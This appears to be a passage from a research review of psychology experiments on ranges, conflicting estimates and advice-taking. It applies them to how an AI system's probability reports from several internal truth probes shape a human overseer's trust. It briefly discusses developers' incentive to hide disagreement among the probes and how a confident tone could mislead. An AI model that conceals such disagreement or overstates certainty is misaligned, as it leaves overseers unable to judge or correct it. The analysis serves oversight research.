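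Forecasters have an incentive to give narrow intervals, which make them look more expert before the event, but also to give wide ones, which are more likely to make them look right afterwards.

The boundary effect doesn't apply directly to a probability range, because a code change turns out to be safe (1) or unsafe (0), and both values fall outside "0.40 to 0.95". If that counted as a miss, every such report would be wrong, even one from a source that knew the exact probability.

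People may judge probability forecasts by a different boundary, 50%. Teigen and colleagues suggest that if a forecaster gives El Niño a 60% chance and it occurs, people may feel the forecaster was on the right track because the chance was better than even. By that standard, "0.40 to 0.95" is partly right whatever happens, because it includes values on both sides of 0.5. The ends of the range could matter again if someone checked many reports together. If 100 code changes were each given this range as their probability of being safe, a reader might count 94 safe changes as a success for the system and 96 as a failure, although chance could easily account for the difference.

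### Anchoring and endpoint weighting

Ranges don't seem to protect people from anchoring. In most anchoring experiments, people see a single irrelevant number before they make an estimate. An experimenter might ask whether they want a computer that costs more or less than $1,000. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* compares such questions with ones that use an interval, such as between $800 and $1,200. Both types of anchor had strong effects in all four experiments, with no significant difference between them.

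This result suggests that replacing 0.75 with a range would still leave the programmer open to anchoring, though experiments can miss a modest difference between the effects of points and intervals. People drawn to the midpoint of the interval from $800 to $1,200 would give much the same answers as people drawn to the single number, $1,000, so the result is not evidence that people favour one end of a range.

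To detect endpoint weighting, an experimenter would need to keep a range's midpoint the same and change its width. The ranges 0.40 to 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.80 both have a midpoint of 0.675. Someone who uses the midpoint would estimate 0.675 for both. Someone who puts 60% of the weight on the low end would estimate 0.62 for the wide range and 0.65 for the narrow one.

The experiments on "over" and "under" don't clearly show either effect. If anchoring had determined the answers about the glacier, people who saw 50% should have found melting more plausible than those who saw 30%, but the 50% group mostly gave reasons against it. People also saw only one end of the range, so they couldn't favour one end over the other. The boundary effect is about how accurate people judge a forecast to be after the event, and in the flood experiment they treated misses at the two ends alike.

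People who misread the brackets misunderstood what the numbers stood for. As a result, they gave the top of the interval as the most likely temperature when asked about the daytime high and the bottom when asked about the night-time low. These answers could easily be mistaken for endpoint weighting, because they appear to put all the weight on one end.

LeClerc's survey of online workers comes closer to testing whether readers favour one end of an interval. Participants' own estimates of future temperature and sea level did not differ between those who saw an interval and those who saw only the projection. If readers had favoured one end, the interval should have moved their estimates towards it. In Dieckmann's intelligence forecasts, by contrast, people who saw a range typically gave a probability above its top. The subject may explain the difference, because many people already have a view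 about climate change but few have one about an invented terrorist plot.

People can also narrow a range instead of favouring one end. In *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, readers of climate projections gave their own lowest and highest values, which both tended to be closer to the centre than the experts' values. The typical reader hardly changed the range when the sources were imprecise but in agreement, and narrowed it by about a third when they were imprecise and disagreed.

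## Experts and epidemic models that disagree

The range from 0.40 to 0.95 arises because three candidate truth features give conflicting results for the code change, so it is more like a dispute among experts than one forecaster's interval. Psychologists have compared people's reactions to conflict between sources with their reactions to imprecision. Other researchers have tested what people conclude when they see many forecasts at once instead of a summary.

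### Measuring conflict and imprecision

Suppose two reviewers each put the chance that the change is safe at 0.40 to 0.95. They agree, but both are vague. If one instead says 0.40 and the other 0.95, both are exact, but they disagree. The lowest and highest values are the same in both cases.

Smithson distinguishes such cases using variance, the average squared distance of a set of numbers from their mean. Imprecision is the variance of each source's lower and upper values, averaged over the sources. Conflict is the variance of the sources' midpoints. When both reviewers say 0.40 to 0.95, each end is 0.275 from the midpoint of 0.675, so the imprecision is 0.275², or 0.076, and the conflict is 0. When one says 0.40 and the other 0.95, the imprecision is 0 and the conflict is 0.076.

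| What the sources report | Imprecision | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 0.40 to 0.95 | 0.076 | 0 |
| One says 0.40, the other 0.95 | 0 | 0.076 |
| One says 0.40 to 0.60, the other 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| Three candidates say 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.062 |

A system that reports its three candidates as one range replaces a conflict of 0.062 with an imprecision of 0.076. The total goes up because the range leaves out 0.90.

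Comparing midpoints misses some of what people regard as conflict. If one reviewer says 0.40 to 0.95 and the other says 0.60 to 0.75, both midpoints are 0.675, so the measure above gives a conflict of 0. Smithson's alternative measure compares the two lower ends and the two upper ends separately, and gives 0.01. In an online survey of 395 North Americans, large majorities saw more conflict in nested intervals like these than in identical ones, which supports the alternative measure. But neither measure predicted that 61.5% would see more conflict in a nested pair than in a pair that only partly overlapped. Smithson suggests some people also treat a difference in width as disagreement, because one expert is vaguer than the other.

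Conflict and imprecision each added to people's overall sense of uncertainty. People didn't fully separate the two, though, since those who saw more conflict in a pair of estimates usually also saw more ambiguity in it.

### Preference for sources that agree

People generally prefer two vague sources that agree to two exact sources that conflict, even when the information is equivalent. Smithson's *Conflict aversion* (1999) found this preference in three studies, and also found that conflicting sources seemed less credible. One possible reason is that disagreement makes people suspect the sources are incompetent or dishonest. Another is that people can agree with both vague sources but have to disagree with at least one of the conflicting ones.

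Two calibrated forecasters can still disagree, so it isn't always fair to suspect experts because they disagree. Dieckmann and colleagues found that people who knew less about a topic were more likely to blame expert disagreement on incompetence, while those who knew more tended to suspect bias or conflicts of interest.

In *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019) measured how strong the preference is. They asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery that had received two collections of 20 artworks, some of which might be forgeries. A different pair of experts had assessed each collection. In a typical task, one pair agreed that 10 works were genuine. The other pair either agreed only that the number was between 8 and 12, or disagreed, with one expert saying 8 and the other 12. Participants chose which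 pair to hire in future. Half the tasks gave only the totals, and the other half gave the experts' verdicts on each artwork.

| Preference | Totals only | Verdict on each artwork |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement over an agreed range | 84% | 85% |
| Exact agreement over conflict | 82% | 82% |
| An agreed range over conflict | 65% | 57% |

Hiring experts who can settle every case is reasonable. The last row is a better test of conflict aversion, and the preference there was only moderate, especially when people could see exactly where the experts disagreed.

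The second experiment by Smithson and colleagues more closely resembles an AI system with several internal signals. The 556 participants collected 12 forecasts from each of two weather companies. On difficult days, one company might say it could give no clear forecast, while the other would say its own models disagreed. In this comparison, the odds that a typical participant would prefer the company with no clear forecast were about 4.4 to 1, and they rose to 6.5 to 1 after participants saw the actual weather, even though both companies had the same mix of forecasts and outcomes. If programmers react in the same way, a developer who reveals that the candidate truth features disagree will lose more trust than one whose system reports only that it is unsure. Developers would then have an incentive to hide the disagreement, even though knowing about it would help an overseer who could investigate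 which candidate to believe.

People also avoid conflicting estimates when choosing a medical treatment. In May 2020, researchers asked 805 Australians to choose between two hypothetical treatments for COVID-19. For the first treatment, two medical experiments both gave a cure rate of 50%. For the second, either both experiments gave a range of 35 to 65%, or one gave 35% and the other 65%. People generally preferred the first treatment, and their preference was stronger when the estimates for the second conflicted than when both gave the same range. Conflicting estimates also reduced their trust in the experiments more than a range did.

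The wording of the outcome affects which kind of estimate people prefer. When the Australian researchers described the share of patients who would "remain ill" instead of the share who would "be cured", people no longer clearly preferred the exact figure to the range, though they still preferred the exact figure to the conflicting ones. In Smithson's 1999 studies, participants strongly preferred imprecision to conflict when the outcome was good, but split almost evenly when it was bad. If a bad outcome was very likely, they preferred conflict, perhaps because the more hopeful source might be right. The same three candidates might therefore bother a programmer more as probabilities that the code is safe than as probabilities of a fault. But describing faults instead of safety is unlikely to restore lost trust. In Smithson's studies, the wording didn't affect how credible people found the sources,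 and participants in the Australian study trusted the medical experiments less when they read about patients who would remain ill.

### Which source gets more weight

*Communication of Ambiguous Risk Information* (Viscusi, Magat and Huber, 1991) reports an experiment on how people combine conflicting risk estimates. The researchers asked 646 people at a shopping centre in North Carolina to imagine moving to one of two polluted areas. For the first area, two scientific studies gave different risks of nerve disease, such as 110 and 240 cases per million people. The risk in the second area was known exactly, and the researchers varied it until the participant found the two areas equally attractive. In this example, someone who gave the two studies equal weight would have found the areas equally attractive when the second area's risk was 175 cases per million.

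| Order of the two studies | People | Average answer | Answered 240 | Answered 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110, then 240 | 58 | 191 | 22% | 0% |
| 240, then 110 | 29 | 170 | 3% | 14% |
| 110, then 240 from a later study | 94 | 197 | 24% | 0% |
| 240, then 110 from a later study | 74 | 159 | 0% | 24% |

The median answer was always between 175 and 185, so the typical person answered close to the midpoint. The averages moved mainly because a minority adopted one study's figure and ignored the other's. They usually chose the figure that came second, even when the researchers had told them the studies were in no particular order.

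Viscusi and colleagues emphasise people's fear of the worst case, but the order of the studies had a much larger effect. The average answer of 191 corresponds to a 62% weight on the higher risk, and 170 corresponds to 46%. These weights average 54%, which is only slightly pessimistic. For the studies with dates, the weights are 67% and 38%, which average about 53%.

Order could change the programmer's decision. Suppose a system reports only the candidates at 0.40 and 0.95 and mentions that researchers found one of them more recently. With the weights from the dated studies, the programmer's estimate would be 0.58 if the newer candidate gave 0.40 and 0.74 if it gave 0.95, which are on opposite sides of the 0.70 threshold. Researchers who search for candidate truth features one at a time have no reason to think that the last one they find is the most truthful, whereas a later scientific study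 may well be better than an earlier one.

People also responded to how far the worst estimate lay from the average. In another part of the survey, the average risk of lymph cancer was 130 cases per million. When the individual studies ranged from 105 to 135, people on average treated this as equivalent to a known risk of 130.4. When the studies ranged from 125 to 155, the average equivalent was significantly higher, although the range was just as wide and the stated average was the same. The code change has a similar skew towards the bad side, because the candidate at 0.40 is 0.35 below the average of 0.75 and the highest is only 0.20 above it.

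This method's main weakness is that it can't separate beliefs from attitudes. Someone who thought the true risk was 175 might still accept a known risk of 190 to avoid the uncertainty. Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1999), in *Smoking Status and Public Responses to Ambiguous Scientific Risk Evidence*, again found that people gave too much weight to the higher risk whatever its source, particularly when experts disagreed. Smokers gave it less weight than non-smokers, so a person's general attitude to risk may affect which expert they follow.

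The gallery experiment avoids part of this problem because Smithson and colleagues asked directly how many artworks were genuine. The next table gives the share of answers at the lowest number consistent with the experts' reports, and the share at the midpoint. (For experts in exact agreement, the midpoint is the number they agreed on, and the low end comes from the range that the uncertain experts would have given.)

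| Experts' report | Low end, totals only | Midpoint, totals only | Low end, each artwork | Midpoint, each artwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 4% | 72% | 3% | 65% |
| An agreed range | 30% | 30% | 49% | 13% |
| Conflict | 34% | 23% | 44% | 12% |

This is stronger evidence of endpoint weighting than the climate and weather studies. When people saw only totals such as "between 8 and 12", about three in ten answers were at the bottom of the range. The share was higher when people saw the experts' individual verdicts, but that result is less convincing, because someone who counted only the artworks that both experts called genuine would reach the low end without being pessimistic. Participants also weren't paid for accuracy, and even when both experts gave the same number, over a quarter of the answers differed from it.

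People weren't clearly more pessimistic about conflict than about imprecision. They chose the low end slightly more often under conflict when they saw only totals, but slightly less often when they saw each verdict. In the weather experiment, 36% of estimates were at the low end for companies whose models disagreed, compared with 40% for companies with no clear forecast. Smithson and colleagues note that earlier research by Viscusi and by Laure Cabantous found more pessimism under conflict. Viscusi and Chesson presented evidence for one explanation, that people feel they have to pick one of the conflicting estimates and think it prudent to pick the worst.

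Professionals don't always treat conflicting estimates as worse than imprecise ones either. Cabantous and colleagues gave American insurers risk estimates from two modelling firms, which either agreed on a range or disagreed. The insurers tended to charge more for catastrophic risks such as floods when the firms disagreed, but more for ordinary risks such as house fires when the firms agreed on a range. It therefore seems safer to conclude that conflict damages trust more than imprecision does, and that both can make estimates more pessimistic.

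A system could also report the disagreement as its own estimate, saying that the probability is "either 0.40 or about 0.9". This would describe the three candidates better than a range, because none of them supports the values in between. In 2015, Smithson knew of no experiment that had described a probability this way, for example as "either 0.2 or 0.5". Existing comparisons between ranges and conflicting experts don't show whether people would treat such a report as vague or as contradictory.

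### Sea-level forecasts with gaps and overlaps

Two experiments published in 2018 examined forecasts that were both imprecise and conflicting. In the first, 130 students in New York read two scientists' forecasts of sea-level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. Each student saw three sets of forecasts, all ranging from 10 to 40 inches. The students could win money for accurate estimates and buy insurance against being wrong.

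| The two scientists' forecasts | Average best estimate | Confidence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Both 10 to 40 inches | 25.9 | 4.28 |
| 10 inches and 40 inches | 25.1 | 3.78 |
| 10 to 25 inches and 25 to 40 inches | 25.2 | 3.98 |

The students' best estimates were all close to the midpoint of 25 inches, so conflict between the forecasts didn't make the students more pessimistic, but it made them less confident and more willing to pay for insurance. They also rated the conflicting forecasts as less credible and less likely to be accurate than the agreed range.

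Some students read that the two forecasts came from the same climate model, and others read that they came from different models. This made no difference to their estimates or confidence. A note that the numbers come from three separate probes might likewise have little effect on the programmer, compared with the numbers themselves.

The second experiment had 937 participants, mostly from a national online panel. Each saw the agreed range, the two conflicting numbers and one of 30 pairs of intervals. The pairs varied in whether the intervals overlapped, touched at one end or had a gap between them, and in whether they were balanced around the middle or bunched towards one end.

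Overlap mainly affected how people judged the forecasts. They rated overlapping intervals, including nested ones, much like an agreed range. Intervals that only touched or had a gap between them were rated much like conflicting numbers. The candidates at 0.90 and 0.95 are far from the one at 0.40, so if people judged them the same way, they would see the full list as conflicting even if each candidate came with a modest margin of error.

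Balance mainly affected people's best estimates. Suppose one scientist gives a narrow forecast near 40 inches and the other gives a wide one that reaches down to 10. The average of the four ends is then well above 25 inches, the midpoint between 10 and 40. For sets like this, best estimates were 4.8 inches below the average of the forecasts, compared with 1.4 inches below for balanced sets and 1.3 inches below for sets bunched near the bottom. Midpoint reading can't fully explain these results, because it would have led to estimates above the average for sets bunched near the bottom.

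People's estimates leaned towards the less alarming end, the opposite of what Viscusi and colleagues found for pollution. People may have distrusted the more alarming forecasts or assumed that a small rise was more likely than a large one. The two conflicting numbers also led to low estimates, with best estimates 3.7 inches below the average, compared with 2.2 inches for the agreed range.

It is therefore hard to predict how a programmer would interpret the three candidates, two of which are close together near the top and one far below. If programmers lean towards the lower number, as people did for sea level, their estimates will fall below 0.75 and may drop below the threshold of 0.70. If they lean towards the more reassuring number, their estimates will rise, because a higher probability of safety is more reassuring. The sea-level experiments can't show which tendency people have, because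 the lower forecast was always the more reassuring one.

### Ten epidemic forecasts and their median

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published weekly forecasts from more than 20 modelling teams, along with an ensemble forecast made from their medians. In *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff (2025) tested how people use the individual forecasts, the ensemble, or both. They chose ten of the CDC's forecasts, each with a best guess and intervals with a 50% and a 95% chance of containing the outcome. Two of the forecasts had intervals with much higher upper ends than the rest.

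In the first study, 309 American adults advised hypothetical friends on whether to send their unvaccinated child back to school. The friends' threshold was 300 new cases per 100,000 people. Participants gave a 95% interval for the next week's cases, judged whether the number would exceed 300, and then gave their advice. About 100 people started with each display.

| First display | Average upper end | Average width | Expected more than 300 cases | Advised school |
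|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten forecasts | 578 | 414 | 79% | 38% |
| Ensemble only | 457 | 256 | 67% | 49% |
| Both together | 480 | 305 | 64% | 55% |

People who saw only the ten forecasts gave the widest intervals on average and the most cautious advice. The two high outliers probably caused this, since the groups' intervals differed at the upper end but hardly at all at the lower end. The outliers seem to have swayed a minority strongly instead of moving everyone a little. The average widths differed significantly between the groups, but a rank-based test, which gives little weight to extreme answers, found no difference. The midpoints of the intervals didn't differ significantly either.

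The first two groups then saw the display they had missed. Those who started with the ten forecasts narrowed their average interval to 296, and those who started with the ensemble widened theirs to 403. The three groups' intervals no longer differed significantly, but their advice still did. Among those who saw the ten forecasts first, 37% advised school, compared with 47% of those who saw the ensemble first and 55% of those who saw everything together. The first group had apparently updated its view of the risk without changing its recommendation. An overseer who sees a worst-case report and can then click through to the full list might do the same.

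The advice is an imperfect measure of how people understood the forecasts. In the group that saw everything together, 64% expected more than 300 cases, yet 55% advised sending the child to school. So at least 19% expected cases above the friends' threshold and still recommended school. They may have followed their own view of the risk, as a programmer may do when they disagree with a threshold set by a bank.

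The second study, run in 2024, tested whether the order of the forecasts matters. In it, 316 people saw the same ten forecasts, this time in a story about whether to vaccinate a friend's child against flu. Some saw the forecasts in random order, some sorted by best guess, and others sorted from the narrowest interval to the widest.

| Order of the ten forecasts | Average width, forecasts only | Average width after adding the ensemble |
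|---|---|---|
| Random | 657 | 513 |
| By best guess | 712 | 541 |
| By width of interval | 839 | 589 |

Sorting by width made the outliers stand out and led people to give the widest ranges. After people also saw the ensemble, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Over 90% of each group recommended the vaccine whatever they saw, so their advice can't show whether the order affected decisions.

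Yang and colleagues recommend showing the individual forecasts and the ensemble together, which prevents some effects of order and layout. People rated the combined display about as helpful as the simpler ones, and those who saw it were just as confident in their interpretation. This is reassuring for developers who worry that a full list will overwhelm an overseer. However, the researchers didn't score anyone's answers against what happened, so their studies don't show whether the combined display leads to better decisions.

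The recommendation also depends on having a good summary. There is some reason to trust the CDC's ensemble, because its intervals for COVID-19 deaths were better calibrated than those of most individual models. A median of candidate truth features has no similar record of calibration. For the code change, the median is 0.90, and it would stay at 0.90 if the lowest candidate fell from 0.40 to 0.01. This is an advantage if the low candidate tracks something irrelevant, but a serious fault if it is the only one that tracks the truth. A programmer who saw 0.90 beside the three candidates might also dismiss the low one as an outlier.

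People may also pay little attention to warnings about outliers. Yang and colleagues cite research in which flagging suspiciously extreme product ratings barely changed consumers' judgements. Experience may matter more, since another study they cite found that less experienced people focused on the consensus when combining several opinions, and gave more weight to extreme opinions as they gained experience.

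### Hurricane paths and cones

Research on hurricanes suggests that showing individual forecasts can have the opposite effect. Forecasters often draw a cone that covers a certain share of the storm's possible paths, but they can also draw the paths as separate lines. In studies that Yang and colleagues review, people who saw separate paths thought the forecast was less uncertain and expected less damage than those who saw a cone. In another experiment, people were less likely to evacuate when they saw an animation of individual paths.

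Part of the difference comes from misreading the cone. People expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they took its width as a sign of the storm's strength. Readers made a similar mistake when they took the ends of a temperature interval for the daytime high and night-time low. Separate lines can also mislead, because people tend to think the storm can go only where there is a line, so a town between two paths may seem safer than it is.

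A cone covers much of the spread between forecasts, while a median reduces the influence of the most extreme ones. Individual forecasts may therefore seem less uncertain than a cone and more uncertain than a median. If so, the programmer could feel more certain seeing the full list instead of the range "0.40 to 0.95", but less certain seeing it instead of the average of 0.75. No hurricane or epidemic study tested this with probabilities of a single event.

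The number of forecasts may also matter. Yang and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 forecasts in which people thought the risk was greater when they saw six or more individual forecasts than when they saw an ensemble. Three forecasts might be too few to produce this effect.

Flood experts who saw separate forecasts were also more inclined to "wait and see" before ordering an evacuation. Waiting is sensible for the programmer if an audit can show which candidate to trust before the software is due. Flood experts have less time, because the water may arrive before the forecasts converge.

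## Advice given with an interval, and trust in its source

A programmer whose software is due tonight can't wait for an audit of a code change, so they have to decide how far to follow an AI system's report on it over their own opinion. Psychologists study this kind of decision by asking people for an estimate, showing them someone else's, and recording how much they revise their own. Some of these experiments vary whether the advice comes with an interval, which tests whether people rely less on a source that expresses uncertainty.

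### Twelve experiments with a best guess

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, who could earn bonuses for accuracy. In the first ten, American sports fans predicted outcomes of upcoming games, such as the total points in a football game. They then saw a best guess, such as 45 points, usually from a statistical model. Some also read that there was a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

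The eleventh experiment, in July 2020, was about how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 August. Each participant saw one of 16 real forecasts, whose best guesses ranged from 141,000 to 166,000 (the actual figure was 152,870). In the twelfth, people predicted the answers to a survey and received advice from a human.

In ten of the experiments, participants chose between submitting their own estimates and submitting the adviser's best guesses. In the other two, they could revise their estimates freely, and Gaertig and Simmons calculated the weight of advice:

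weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the programmer first estimates a 0.55 chance that the change is safe, sees the system's estimate of 0.75, and revises that to 0.60. The weight of advice is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. It would be 0 if they ignored the system and 1 if they adopted its number.

The table shows how often people chose the adviser's best guess, or the weight of advice where Gaertig and Simmons used that measure.

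| Experiment | Stated chance of interval | Best guess only | With interval | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Basketball | 75% | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2. Basketball | 90% | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3. Basketball, one choice for all games | 90% | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4. Baseball | 90% | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5. Baseball | 90% | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6. Baseball, human adviser | 90% | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
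| 7. Baseball | 90% | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
| 8. Football | 75% | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| 9. Football | 75% | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10. Football, weight of advice | 75% | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| 11. COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | 95% | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 12. Survey answers, human adviser | 75% | 34.8% | 40.6% | Yes |
| 12. Survey answers, human adviser | 95% | 34.8% | 40.8% | Yes |

People followed the advice more when it came with an interval in every experiment except the fourth, where the difference was small and not significant. Participants in that experiment had no information about how many hits a baseball game usually produces, and 14% of them made very extreme predictions. They followed the advice about half the time with or without an interval, perhaps because they had little other information.

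The effect is small, about 3 percentage points in the sports experiments, and would rarely change the programmer's verdict. With the weights from the COVID-19 experiment, a programmer who started at 0.65 and received advice of 0.75 would end at 0.698 without an interval and 0.702 with one. Those values lie on either side of the 0.70 threshold, but few programmers would start at an estimate where such a small difference changes the verdict. A small average effect can also include larger shifts by a few people.

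Participants saw the best guess in every format. The results therefore support adding a range to an estimate of 0.75, but don't show what happens when a system reports only "0.40 to 0.95". Weight of advice isn't well defined for a bare range, because the formula needs a single number as the advice. If the programmer moves from 0.55 to 0.60 after seeing the range, the weight is 0.40 measured against the midpoint and −0.33 measured against the low end.

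### Why an interval makes people follow advice more

People seem to think that a best guess is more accurate when it comes with an interval. In the twelfth experiment, participants rated the adviser's accuracy from 1 to 9. The best guesses were the same in every condition, but the average rating was 5.37 for the best guess alone, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval. Participants' ratings of their own accuracy didn't change. When Gaertig and Simmons controlled for the adviser's perceived accuracy, the effect of the interval fell from 5.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause, but the result fits their suggestion that people find an adviser more credible for recognising that the future is uncertain.

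The width of the interval did not affect how often people followed the advice. Gaertig and Simmons infer that people may care more about whether an adviser takes uncertainty into account than about how much uncertainty there is. However, both widths they tested were informative. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 75% intervals extended 5 or 6 points either side of the best guess, and the 95% intervals extended 7 to 10 points. By contrast, the range from 0.40 to 0.95 covers more than half of its scale.

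People can also use an interval to check their own estimates. Gaertig and Simmons sorted estimates by whether they fell inside or outside the interval, and applied the same cutoffs to the estimates of people who never saw it.

| Experiment | First estimate | Best guess only | With interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | Inside | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| COVID-19 deaths, weight of advice | Outside | 0.49 | 0.56 |
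| Survey answers, 95% interval | Inside | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Survey answers, 95% interval | Outside | 36.3% | 46.3% |

When people's first estimates fell outside the interval, they followed the advice significantly more than they did without an interval in eight of the eleven experiments that allowed this comparison. When their first estimates fell inside it, the effect was weaker, and in the COVID-19 experiment it was significantly reversed. A programmer whose first estimate was 0.25 might therefore move towards a system's estimate of 0.75 with a range of 0.40 to 0.95, while a colleague who started at 0.60 might feel free to stay there. A very wide range would contain most people's first estimates, so it could reduce reliance on the advice.

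It makes sense to doubt an estimate outside a calibrated 95% interval. An estimate outside the range of the candidate truth features is less suspect, because that range has no stated chance of containing the right value.

### Following good and bad advice

Adding an interval doesn't make the best guess more accurate. If it persuades people to follow the advice more often, they benefit only when the advice is better than their own judgement. Suppose the advice is on average 2 points closer to the final score than a person's own guess. Following it in another 3% of games then reduces their average error by 0.06 points. If the advice is 2 points further away, their average error rises by the same amount.

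Following the advice was the better choice in most of these experiments. Wherever Gaertig and Simmons designed the advice to be good, its best guesses were on average closer to the outcomes than the participants' own. People still mostly preferred their own predictions, so the interval moved them slightly toward the better choice.

In the sixth experiment, though, the human adviser's predictions were random and less accurate than the participants' own. Adding an interval still raised the share of choices that followed the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. When the participant's own prediction fell outside the interval, the share rose from 45.8% to 58.8%. The interval therefore increased over-reliance, especially for participants who had the most to lose by abandoning their own prediction.

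The seventh experiment directly compared good advice with random advice. People followed the good advice about 8 percentage points more often, so they noticed some difference in quality. But the interval had about the same effect on both kinds of advice.

Seeing the adviser's track record didn't change the effect of an interval either. In the fourth, fifth and sixth experiments, some participants first saw how the adviser's predictions for 15 recent games had turned out. This made them follow the advice less in the fifth and sixth experiments but more in the fourth, where the results may also have taught them how many hits to expect. In the fifth, the model predicted better than the participants did, so seeing its mistakes put them off good advice. None of the participants who saw a track record learned whether their own decisions to follow or reject the advice had been right, and such feedback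 might have had a different effect.

The programmer doesn't know whether the candidate truth features give good advice on code that nobody can check. If overseers follow a system more after it starts to report ranges, a developer therefore can't count that as a success without knowing whether the overseers also became better at rejecting its mistakes.

### Trust in a number and trust in its source

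People can trust a source for being open about uncertainty and still trust its number less. That would be reasonable, because an interval shows that the number may be inaccurate. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people that measured trust in the number and trust in the source separately. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website with 1,531 people.

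In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One text gave the number of unemployed people in the UK as 1,484,000. Some readers also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others instead saw a vague caveat that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70 to 80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. The range was 10 to 34%. The next table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

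| Study | Trust in | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | Source | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Number | 4.12 | 3.98 | 3.86 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | Source | 4.48 | 4.42 | 4.35 |

The range had no significant effect on trust in the source in either study. It slightly reduced trust in the number, but this effect was significant only in the much larger 12-country study. The vague caveat reduced both kinds of trust, and in the first experiment by van der Bles and colleagues it reduced trust in the number by a full point. When they repeated that experiment with the unemployment figure, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in the source. People's existing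 beliefs about a topic affected how much they trusted the figures, but not how they responded to the uncertainty.

The results varied somewhat among the 12 countries. The vague caveat significantly reduced trust in the number only in China, France, the UK and the US, and the range did so only in South Korea. Neither had a significant effect on trust in the source in any single country. Much of the earlier research used British and American participants, so its results may overstate how much a vague caveat would reduce overseers' trust elsewhere.

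A caveat without numbers leaves readers to guess how wrong the estimate might be, and they may have reason to be suspicious of it. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people with an incentive to persuade were 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. The experts in their experiments also slanted their words more than their numbers. A system that reports "0.75, but this is uncertain" would therefore probably lose more trust than one that reports 0.75 with a range, and the programmer would learn less from it.

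These findings don't show that people adjust their trust to the size of the uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around the unemployment figure in their second experiment, and this didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the figure was. Even the doubled range went only about 10% above and below the estimate, so people might still respond differently to a range as wide as 0.40 to 0.95.

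### Confidence as a sign of knowledge

Other research suggests that expressing uncertainty does make an adviser less credible. People often assume that someone who seems more confident knows more, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In studies that Gaertig and Simmons review, people tended to choose advisers who gave more precise estimates. They also preferred overconfident advisers to well-calibrated ones, at least when they couldn't easily find out who had been right, as is often the case for overseers of AI systems.

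However, an adviser can give an uncertain forecast confidently. Gaertig and Simmons tested the effects of the adviser's confidence and the advice's certainty separately in 11 earlier experiments with 4,806 people, reported in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but they didn't dislike advisers who gave ranges or numerical probabilities, or who said that one outcome was "more likely" than another. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

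This suggests that a developer could preserve trust by having the system state its range without apologising for it. Whether that would be honest depends on which claim the system states confidently. It is certain that three candidates gave values between 0.40 and 0.95, but not that the true probability lies in that range, and a confident tone could lead the programmer to accept both claims.

### When the answer is knowable

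Most of the advice in the 12 experiments was about the future, but a code change is already safe or unsafe, and someone with enough knowledge could work out which. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023) presented evidence in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty* that this difference matters. They argued that people find exact predictions more credible when an answer seems knowable, and ranges more credible when it seems to depend on chance.

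In one study, 299 people compared an expert who gave a single figure with one who gave a range. For example, one expert predicted that an investment would grow to $6,000, and the other predicted between $5,000 and $7,000. The more random a person thought the outcome was, the more credible they found the range. The correlations were between 0.35 and 0.43 for investments, builders' bids and climate projections.

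In the next experiment, 700 people saw a company's past share prices and imagined hiring a trader. Five candidates had predicted the price a month ahead, and their predictions varied in width from exactly $575 to a range of $495 to $655. A chart of price changes made the future price seem more random and less knowable than a chart of the price itself did. People who saw the chart of changes favoured slightly wider ranges, by about a third of the step from one candidate to the next. Rude and colleagues found similar shifts with articles that described court settlements or weight loss as either knowable or random.

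The last experiment used two games in the 2023 basketball finals. For a game played three days earlier, 199 people rated spectators who recalled the total score as exactly 203 points or as various ranges around it. They rated spectators who gave wider ranges less favourably. For a game to be played that evening, they preferred predictions of medium width.

If the same applies to AI systems, the programmer may find 0.75 more credible than "0.40 to 0.95". But someone who watched a game should know the score, so a vague answer is a good reason to doubt their memory. An AI system hasn't observed whether the code is safe, even though the answer exists. A probability of 0.75 also differs from an exact score because it already expresses uncertainty. An exact answer about the code would be "safe" or "unsafe". Rude and colleagues tested ranges of points, pounds and dollars, so their results don't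 show whether people regard a single probability as an exact answer.
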